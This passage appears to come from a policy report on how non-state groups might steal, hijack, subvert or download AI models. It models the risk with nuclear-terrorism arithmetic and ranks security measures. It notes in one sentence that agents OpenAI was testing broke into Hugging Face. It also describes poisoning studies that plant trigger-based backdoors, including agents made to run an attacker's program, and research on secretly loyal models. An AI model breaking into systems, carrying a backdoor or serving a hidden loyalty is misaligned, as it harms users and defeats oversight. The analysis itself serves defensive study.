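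AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it did not change anything on customers' systems. The hacker, who wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, according to SC Media. Both accounts could be true, but the hacker had an obvious reason to claim good intentions. Amazon's checks did not catch the change before release. After security researchers reported it, AWS replaced the credential, removed the code and issued a clean version. AWS at first described the modification only as "attempted".

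The hacker did not alter the model, and someone with the same access could have added ordinary malicious code instead. Criminals were slipping such code into software updates long before AI assistants existed. Unlike ordinary code, though, an assistant can adapt a general instruction to whatever it finds on each computer. Grok's altered instructions could only produce offensive text, whereas Amazon Q could run commands.

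This case is the better evidence that a non-state attacker can subvert an AI product without an insider. Through one credential with poorly restricted permissions, the attacker reached a very large number of computers, but did not damage them. In a January bulletin, AWS (2026) described a related problem that researchers had found in several of its other public projects. AWS checked the rest of its projects and found no sign that any other attacker had exploited the problem.

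### Poisoned training data

Corrupting a model's training is more ambitious, but an outsider can attempt it by planting text online. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, the attack would become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

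Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The models were supposed to behave normally otherwise.

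The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

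The researchers also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to give it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the text. The backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers trained the model further on clean text alone.

These results don't show that somebody could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and more complex ones may be harder to teach. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over 200 times larger than the largest model in the study. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, but they did this by planting examples in the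 later training data, which outsiders can rarely reach.

Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting specific material into a training set. It also thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the planted documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues weakened one of these reassurances. They trained small models on text that included planted documents, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. This time the hidden behaviour was dangerous, since the trigger made the agent run a program the attacker had chosen. The backdoor survived the clean post-training, especially in the larger models.

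The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent obeyed the hidden command at least once in 32 attempts. Planted documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training text.

| Size of model | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the attacker must supply |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

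A trigger that occurs in ordinary requests is more dangerous, because the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model's release. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. They also did about as well as clean models on ability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

However, 0.1 per cent of the text in this study amounts to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the largest model obeyed on 1.4 per cent of requests, again counting any success in 32 attempts. They trained only one model at that level, so the figure is uncertain. That rate might be enough for an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users, but it is far from reliable. The command was also fixed in advance, and the study doesn't show that an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to each victim. Success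 rose with model size, which suggests that frontier models may be more vulnerable, but even the largest model tested was far smaller than those.

At least one outsider has apparently poisoned a prominent AI model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit the text to get around R1's safeguards. This added little to what users could already do with an open-weight model like R1, but the same technique would be more useful against a model whose weights are private.

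### Hidden loyalties

A model might also work for someone other than its owner without a trigger. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users or auditors. A model with a narrow loyalty might add one flaw to one company's software, while one with a broad loyalty would judge for itself, in every conversation, how best to help the actor.

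Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models. In a 2026 experiment that the agenda describes, direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when auditors knew its general form. Broad loyalties remain hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough to scheme for an attacker in this way, but expect this could soon change. Their view of current models has looked less secure since July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks could be catastrophic only once AI is much more capable than today.

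An outsider who scatters text across the web can't control what a model learns from it precisely enough to be confident of planting a broad loyalty. An insider can work directly on the post-training data, study the filters meant to catch planted material, or replace the approved weights with altered ones. Engineers who train models have this access, and senior executives can demand it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence any review of their actions.

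Executives and states also have more to gain than terrorist groups. A model that secretly favoured a chief executive could help that person for years while governments and companies relied on it for advice. A state could recruit an employee to make a model secretly loyal to it, then use the model to gather intelligence or weaken a rival's weapons. A terrorist group planning a single attack would usually have easier options, because tampering would require it to recruit one of a small number of employees and then wait for the company to finish and release the model.

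*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can start from the fact that each secret loyalty favours somebody in particular. Auditors could list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats them differently from comparable people or organisations. This would work better for a president or chief executive than for an obscure gang that auditors might not think to list. Auditors would also have to distinguish planted loyalties from accidental ones. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, and xAI said this was unintended.

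### Sabotage at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have a much longer history of sabotage, and most of the known suspects are insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite an American study that found 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. They also mention a more recent case at the San Onofre plant in California, where staff in 2012 found engine coolant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator. The coolant would have made the generator fail if the plant had needed it.

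The most spectacular case took place in 1982 at the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa. Rodney Wilkinson, an insider working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the steel vessel that was to hold the reactor's core. The plant had not yet begun operating, and Bunn and Sagan think he meant to send a message rather than spread radioactivity.

Unlike the known nuclear thieves, Wilkinson worked with an organised non-state group. Sabotage is simpler than theft for such a group because the group doesn't have to smuggle anything out, find a buyer or build a bomb. The Koeberg attack therefore supports the idea that a group might use an insider to attack an AI system.

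The sabotage at Doel 4 in Belgium was less dramatic, but the repairs and lost production cost nearly 140 million euros, according to the broadcaster BRF. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that on 5 August 2014 somebody opened a valve by hand in a system designed to drain 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine if there was a fire. The turbine seized up and the reactor shut down automatically. According to Electrabel's *Doel 4*, the damage was confined to the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the plant did not restart until 19 December.

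A company spokesman blamed the shutdown of Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear reactor on "intentional manipulation" and said no outsiders had entered the plant, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). Belgian regulators also thought a worker had probably caused it deliberately, World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reports. But a seven-year investigation never identified the culprit. Ilyass Boughalab, the former Doel worker who joined terrorists in Syria, had left the plant two years before the shutdown.

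The changes to Grok were similar to the Doel sabotage in that one employee could apparently do the damage with a single action that nobody else approved. An AI company should find it easier to identify the culprit, because software can record who changed what, while there is usually no record of who turned a valve. The Amazon case differs from Doel because many software projects depend on changes proposed by strangers, which gives outsiders more opportunities than they have at a power company. An altered software update can also reach customers all over the world, whereas a saboteur at Doel could damage only one plant.

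### Checking changes, releases and training data

The cheapest protection is to require a second person's approval for every change to a system prompt or a release, and to make the rule impossible to bypass. xAI promised to do this after the May incident. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can use the published prompts to spot a suspicious instruction, if the company runs the same version it publishes. To guard against hidden loyalties, the approval rule would have to apply to executives too, as the research agenda recommends.

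Requiring approval does little good if an attacker can skip it with a stolen credential. In another bulletin, AWS (2025) advises customers to remove automated systems' permission to change code unless those systems absolutely need it. If Amazon had followed this advice, the wiping instruction would probably not have reached a release.

Signed releases protect against a different attack, in which somebody swaps an approved file for an altered one. The developer computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it. Computers can then refuse any version without a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model serving customers still matches the approved hash. These checks would not have stopped the Amazon attack, because Amazon's own release process packaged the altered code and would have given it a genuine signature. Weights are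 also much harder to check this way during training, when they change constantly.

Records of training data can show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what was done to it afterwards. Developers can use them to favour trusted sources and to trace the cause of a backdoor if they discover one. But the records don't show which documents are harmful, and even a very good filter may miss some. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of planted documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this could still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a very large model. Planting so many documents would at least give the developer more chances to notice a pattern.

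Because no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what an agent can do. Its owner can run it in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked rules for agents' permissions as the third most important area for improvement. These limits help whether the attacker has changed the prompt, the software or the weights. They are less reliable if an insider can also tamper with the program that monitors the agent, so the research agenda suggests getting that program from an independent source.

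## Where security spending reduces the most risk

An AI company could spend its security budget on guarding model weights, vetting staff, checking suppliers or watching customers' accounts. A government could spend the same money on repairing software or controlling dangerous bacteria, which would limit the harm whichever AI model an attacker used. Analysts could compare these options with the method Bunn used in his 2006 model of nuclear terrorism. He split a plot into steps, gave each step a probability, and calculated how far the overall risk would fall if a policy changed one of those probabilities.

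### The arithmetic of a nuclear plot

In some earlier models, every nuclear site had its own fixed chance of a theft, so the total risk grew with each new site. Bunn thought it more realistic to assume that a few groups would make a few attempts. His example has two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year on average between them. Each attempt follows one of four routes.

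| Route to a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. If it succeeds, the group has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with a working bomb and then a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 5.6 per cent chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent, and the risk over ten years is 29 per cent.

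With these numbers, halving the success rate of insider theft would lower the ten-year risk from 29 to about 23 per cent. The same improvement against outsiders would lower it only to about 27 per cent, because Bunn assumed that groups try that route less often and fail more often. Halving the chance of a transfer from a state would hardly change the total.

In Bunn's example, a security upgrade halves the success rate of both kinds of theft and cuts that of black-market purchases by 40 per cent. Bunn also assumes that each group makes a fifth fewer attempts because its chances are worse. An attempt's chance of obtaining the material falls from 0.20 to 0.111, and Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls to 14 per cent. Without the drop in attempts, the risk would be 17 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from making attempts fail rather than from deterring them.

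Bunn's counter-terrorism example contains a mistake. The imagined policy removes a fifth of the groups and makes the others 40 per cent less likely to succeed, and Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls to 9.4 per cent. But he took the 40 per cent off the yearly risk (0.034) instead of the risk per attempt (0.056), so he counted the rarity of attempts twice. The correct calculation gives a risk of 0.0336 per attempt and about 15 per cent over ten years, so the policy roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a third. The published working also contains misprints, such as 0.5 for the 0.05 chance of a transfer from a state, but these don't affect his results.

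After the correction, counter-terrorism and guarding the material reduce risk about equally, although the published results made counter-terrorism look considerably more effective. Bunn chose the size of both effects for illustration, so even the corrected results are of little use for judging real policies.

In the model, halving the chance that a group can turn its material into a working bomb would reduce the ten-year risk to about 16 per cent. This is a larger reduction than halving the success of any single route would achieve, because every route shares this step. Bunn still gives priority to preventing theft, which governments can influence more reliably than a group's ability to build a bomb.

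### The same sum for AI

The table below adapts Bunn's approach to a group that wants to use an AI model to cause serious harm. The inputs are invented to show how the calculation works and which assumptions it depends on. Harm is scored relative to a stolen frontier model without safeguards, which counts as 1. A hijacked model scores lower because its owner can cut off access, and a downloaded model scores lower because it is usually less capable.

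| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Harm if it succeeds | Share × success × harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stealing | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Hijacking | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0315 |
| Subverting | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Downloading | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1000 |
| Building | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| All routes | 1.00 | | | 0.1341 |

Downloading accounts for about three-quarters of the expected harm and hijacking for most of the rest. A stolen model is the most dangerous kind a group could obtain, but stealing accounts for less than 1 per cent of the expected harm because few groups try it and nearly all of those fail.

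Halving the success rate of hijacking would reduce risk by 0.01575 (0.35 × 0.15 × 0.3), while making theft ten times harder would reduce it by only 0.0009. Controls on hijacking would therefore be better value even if they cost 17 times as much as theft protection. With the other inputs unchanged, theft protection would reduce risk more only if a stolen model did more than 17.5 times the harm assumed here, or nearly 90 times the harm of a downloaded one.

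Such a large ratio is possible. If a guarded model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and no open-weight model could, a downloaded model would add almost nothing to that danger, and theft would matter far more than the table suggests. But a ratio of 90 is hard to believe for fraud or ordinary hacking, where weaker models are already useful.

Smaller changes can also reverse the ranking. If stealing made up 20 per cent of attempts, with the extra attempts coming from people who would otherwise have downloaded a model, and succeeded 10 per cent of the time, making theft ten times harder would reduce the risk by 0.018, a larger reduction than halving hijacking would bring. A developer with poor security might well face such odds, so the first improvements at a careless company reduce risk much more than further improvements at a careful one.

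Building contributes so little to the total risk that even a large error in its estimate would hardly matter. If the leaks of know-how that worry Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made builders ten times as likely to succeed, building's contribution would rise only to 0.001, the same as stealing. A leaked method for making a downloaded model more dangerous would be much worse, because it would increase the harm from downloaded models, which already contribute the most risk in the table.

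The table leaves out customers who misuse their own accounts. Account monitoring would catch some of them as well as hijackers, so these figures probably understate its value.

### When attackers change route

The calculations so far leave out displacement, in which an attacker who fails on one route tries another. This can undo much of the benefit of security spending. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites research on the metal detectors that airports installed to stop hijackers. Hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination attempts, which killed about as many people, so the detectors did not make people safer overall.

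Bunn expected groups to choose whichever method they thought most likely to work, but his calculation kept the share of groups using each method fixed. If every group in his example chose the method with the best odds, all of them would use insiders and the ten-year risk would be 41 per cent. If insiders then became half as likely to succeed, the groups would switch to outside thieves or the black market, where the odds are 20 per cent, and the risk would fall to 29 per cent. Further spending against insiders would not reduce the risk any more until the other methods also became harder.

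In the AI example, a group that cared only about expected harm would multiply each route's chance of success by the harm it would cause. Downloading scores 0.2, hijacking 0.09, subverting 0.03, stealing 0.02 and building 0.002, so every group would download an open-weight model. Average harm per attempt would rise from 0.134 to 0.2, and developers could not lower it by protecting their guarded models.

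A group would do better to steal a model than to download an open one only if it valued the stolen model more than 50 times as highly, because theft has a 2 per cent chance of success and downloading always works. If better security cut the chance of theft succeeding to 0.2 per cent, the group would have to value the stolen model more than 500 times as highly. For hijacking, the threshold is only 3.3 times, which may be one reason people hijack accounts and nobody is known to have stolen frontier weights.

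The figure of 50 assumes that the group must choose one route. In practice, a group whose theft fails can usually still download a model, unless the police catch it first. On the scale above, trying theft first would add 0.02 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.016, to the value the group could expect, which is 8 per cent of the value of the open model. A gang working from a safe country might try this if an attempt took few resources, but a terrorist cell that risked exposing its whole network probably would not.

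Displacement also shrinks the savings calculated earlier. If everyone blocked by better controls on hijacking downloaded an open model instead, the harm each did would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 rather than to zero. Halving hijacking would then save 0.00525, a third of the original figure. Theft protection would lose less, because the harm done by a thief who switched to an open model would fall from 1 to 0.2. Its saving would drop only from 0.0009 to 0.00072. Controls on hijacking would still save about seven times as much as theft protection, down from 17.5 times.

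Something like displacement may already have happened among Chinese AI companies. CNAS, an American security think tank, points out that American developers invested heavily in protecting their weights and that adversarial distillation bypasses those defences (CNAS, 2026). However, the Chinese companies might have chosen distillation anyway because it was cheap, and they are businesses with large data centres, not terrorist groups.

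### How high the floor is

The value of protecting guarded models depends on how much more dangerous they are than the models anyone can download. Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability, but a lag in months only partly measures the difference in danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a more direct comparison for biology. It reports that in August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical laboratory knowledge that helps people troubleshoot experiments. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

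A group would have had little reason to steal a model for an advantage of that size. But the test measured answers to questions rather than success in a laboratory, and closed models have improved since then. The similar scores also don't show that the two models are dangerous, since both may fall short of what an attacker needs.

Safeguards on open models do little to reduce the baseline risk. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A group can therefore download a version that someone else has already altered.

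The table may still overstate the risk from downloading, because it gives downloaders a 100 per cent chance of success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes money and expertise. If only half of the groups that downloaded a model could use it, downloading would contribute 0.05 instead of 0.1. That would still be more than all the other routes combined, and smaller models will make running and retraining easier.

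### How far to trust such models

Expert estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism vary so widely that some researchers think nobody should put a number on it. Downes and Hobbs report yearly estimates ranging from one in three billion, attributed to Mueller, to more than one in two, attributed to the political scientist Graham Allison. The low figure is close to the chance that a group would complete 20 required steps if it had a one-in-three chance at each.

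The highest estimate may be a misreading of Allison's 2004 book, which Bunn cites among his sources for estimates of up to 50 per cent over a decade, or less than 7 per cent a year. Even with that correction, the highest estimate would be about 200 million times the lowest, a gap too large to come from ordinary disagreement about evidence.

Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant data to estimate it well. Insurers, by contrast, can work out how often young men crash their cars because thousands do so every year. Bunn's figures for the black market rest largely on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which bought any nuclear material. His estimate of 29 per cent happened to match the average answer in a 2005 survey of security experts, but they were guessing too, so the match doesn't show that his estimate is accurate.

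Downes and Hobbs's most damaging objection is that Bunn's calculation takes the share of attempts on each route as an input, when a group picks its route by looking at the defences. They argue that a good model would derive the attackers' choices from their aims and options instead of assuming them. They cite the US National Research Council, which made the same criticism of official estimates of bioterrorism. Bunn acknowledged that terrorists might respond to better security by recruiting more people or buying better weapons, but his equations don't include this.

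Both objections apply to the AI table. The figures in its share column are assumed, and working out each group's best route is only a crude fix, since real groups have different skills, fears and beliefs. The 0.1341 total is therefore meaningless as a forecast. The comparisons are more useful because they show what someone would have to believe to prefer one measure over another. Downes and Hobbs similarly defend models as a way to organise thinking and locate disagreements.

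Some disagreements about AI are easier to settle than those about nuclear terrorism. A developer can hire people to try to hijack its models and count how often they succeed. It can also compare open and closed models on the same dangerous tasks. But the number of groups considering theft is hard to measure, so a sensible spending plan should not depend heavily on it.

### Comparing the measures

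The ranking below concerns non-state groups only. A company that also fears states would give more weight to the strongest protections.

| Measure | Routes it mainly affects | Cost | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users at suppliers | Hijacking | Low | One clear case, Claude Mythos |
| Fewer copies of weights | Stealing | Low, with some inconvenience | Two leaks from copies held outside the developer |
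| Insider controls | Stealing, subverting | Moderate, mostly slower research | Many insider thefts, though none known of frontier weights |
| Account monitoring | Hijacking, customers' misuse | Moderate and continuing | Several caught offenders, an unknown number missed |
| Defences against the harm itself | All | Varies widely, often high | Good for software, less certain for biology |
| SL4 | Stealing | High, two to three years | Expert judgment |
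| SL5 | Stealing by states | Tens of billions of dollars, at least five years | Expert judgment, with no working example |

Controlling suppliers' access probably offers the best return. Limiting access to a list of named people costs very little and is practical for a restricted model, which has few users. The evidence comes mainly from one incident, but of the routes that security measures can block, hijacking is the one attackers are known to use.

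Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them is also cheap enough to justify, even if theft is rare. Suppose each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year would be about 9.5 per cent with 1,000 such people and 0.5 per cent with 50. Cutting access this much would exceed the tenfold reduction in the table, at least for theft by insiders, and would require no new buildings or technology.

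Bunn advises owners of nuclear material to keep it at fewer sites, because they can then defend each one better for less money. The amount at each site matters less, since a store with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (Bunn, 2007) ranks sites by combining their security, the threats they face, and the quantity and quality of what they hold. An AI company could similarly rank every place that holds its weights, including cloud providers and test machines. It would probably find that the worst-protected copy needed attention first.

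The same reasoning applies across the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments about security. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will target the less secure company. Raising that company to SL3 would reduce the risk more than raising its rival from SL3 to SL4.

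Insider controls are harder to rank because some are cheap rules and others are expensive and disruptive. Requiring a second person to approve copies and releases belongs near the top, since it also guards against subversion. Compartmentalizing most of a company's research belongs much lower, because it slows everyone down to protect secrets that few terrorists could use.

*AI Security Priorities* compares the cost-effectiveness of some of these options. Fourteen experts scored proposed projects for importance, and seven others scored the effort required. The researchers divided importance by effort, then by one plus the number of existing projects with the same aim. Government-backed background checks for staff in sensitive roles scored 0.48. A tamper-proof device for holding weights scored 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, although the experts rated both as more important than background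 checks.

These scores favour cheap controls on people over expensive hardware, as the AI table does, but they measure something slightly different. A low score can mean that many others are already working on a problem, which is a reason for a new funder to look elsewhere but not for a company to do without the technology. The importance scale also jumps from 10 to 100 between the top two ratings, so one expert changing a rating could move an average by more than six points. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and projects of both kinds scored well. The paper discloses this conflict, and the ratings came from the invited experts.

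The high score for background checks also fits poorly with the fact that such checks did not stop Schulte or Williams. *AI Security Priorities* does recommend repeating the checks and looking at people's finances, which might have drawn attention to Williams's watches and jewellery. The repeated checks are probably more useful than the first one.

Monitoring accounts costs more than keeping a list of suppliers' staff, and it has to continue indefinitely. But a provider can automate much of it, so the cost need not rise in proportion to the number of customers. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) recommends this kind of enforcement because, as costs fall, more and more people would find a dangerous capability worth acquiring. However, monitoring has no effect on downloaded models, and very strict monitoring might lead more people to use them.

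Only defences against the harm itself work on every route. In the AI table, reducing all harm by 12 per cent would prevent slightly more harm than halving the success of hijacking. The benefit would remain if attackers switched models, because they would face the same defences. Sytsma reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that controls on models work only for a limited period, which governments should use to protect the scarce things needed to turn an AI capability into harm.

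The scarce ingredients of a biological weapon include dangerous bacteria and practical skill, both of which Aum Shinrikyo seems to have lacked. A cyberattacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired, and many victims of EternalBlue hadn't repaired the flaw it exploited.

In Bunn's nuclear case, guarding fissile material weakens every plot at once. The main difference with AI is that many AI-assisted plots can begin with a free download, so the bottleneck they share comes later, in the laboratory or on the victim's computer. Defences there can be expensive, and nobody has shown that they can achieve a 12 per cent reduction for every kind of harm. They belong near the top of a government's list of priorities, but an AI company has less power to provide them.

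SL4 and SL5 come last for this purpose because they mainly address theft, which the cheaper measures already make harder. A company might still adopt parts of SL4 early, such as limits on outgoing data. RAND's levels leave out misuse of legitimate access and plans for limiting the damage after a theft, though RAND notes that both are important. A company that measured its progress only by its security level could spend heavily without addressing the two largest lines in the AI table.

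### Who would pay

Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, because a thief could give a valuable product to a rival. They have much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, which Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives as one cause of underinvestment in security. The other is competition, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

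Suppose a measure costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, 5 per cent of which would fall on the company. Society would gain ten times the measure's cost, but the company would save only $25 million and so lose money by acting alone. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage, and a subsidy could cover the remaining loss.

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three with private investment, and that SL5 would take at least five years with government support. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. As a first step, he suggests small pilot sites that would run models but not train them.

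Spending on that scale may be reasonable as protection against rival states. It would be poor value against terrorists and gangs, who could use an open model or a borrowed account instead, so the threat from such groups would not justify the budget.

The cheap measures need little public money, but companies may need a push to adopt them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four options for AI. Government standards backed by inspections and penalties would achieve the most security but impose the largest burden. Making security a condition of federal contracts would reach only companies that wanted the contracts. An industry group that issued certificates might set easy requirements to attract members, and under self-regulation,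 standards would vary between companies.

The highest-ranked measures, such as keeping a list of authorised users and deleting forgotten copies, take little time from research, so the usual complaint that strict rules stifle innovation is weaker for them. A government could require these measures everywhere and negotiate the costliest protections, which would fit the principle of proportionality that Mitch and colleagues recommend. The rules would also have to cover suppliers, because a rule that covered only the developer's own offices would not have applied to the Mythos case.

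### What the law requires

The European Union already imposes a legal duty of this kind. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. The duty therefore covers hijacking as well as stealing. A Code of Practice sets out the details, including access controls, encryption, protection against insiders and independent testing.

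Companies that follow the Code set their own security goals based on foreseeable threats. This lets a company spend most where its risks are greatest, but people can disagree about how much security is enough. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Code is voluntary and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. The guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its physical infrastructure as incidents that a provider must report. They matter because the Commission is the only enforcer, but a company could still dispute the Commission's interpretation.

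*AI Security Priorities* cites a proposed section of the 2026 US defence authorisation bill as an example of how Congress could act. The section would set physical and cybersecurity requirements for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense, including protection against insiders. Because the requirements would be tied to contracts, they would not cover a developer that sold nothing to the military.

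The European Code concentrates on preventing unauthorised copying of a model's weights until the developer publishes the model or securely deletes it. A company may therefore have to guard its weights against a gang for months and then release them openly, which gives the same gang a copy. Deciding whether that release is acceptable is separate from deciding how well to guard the weights beforehand, and it probably has more effect on the risk from most non-state groups.
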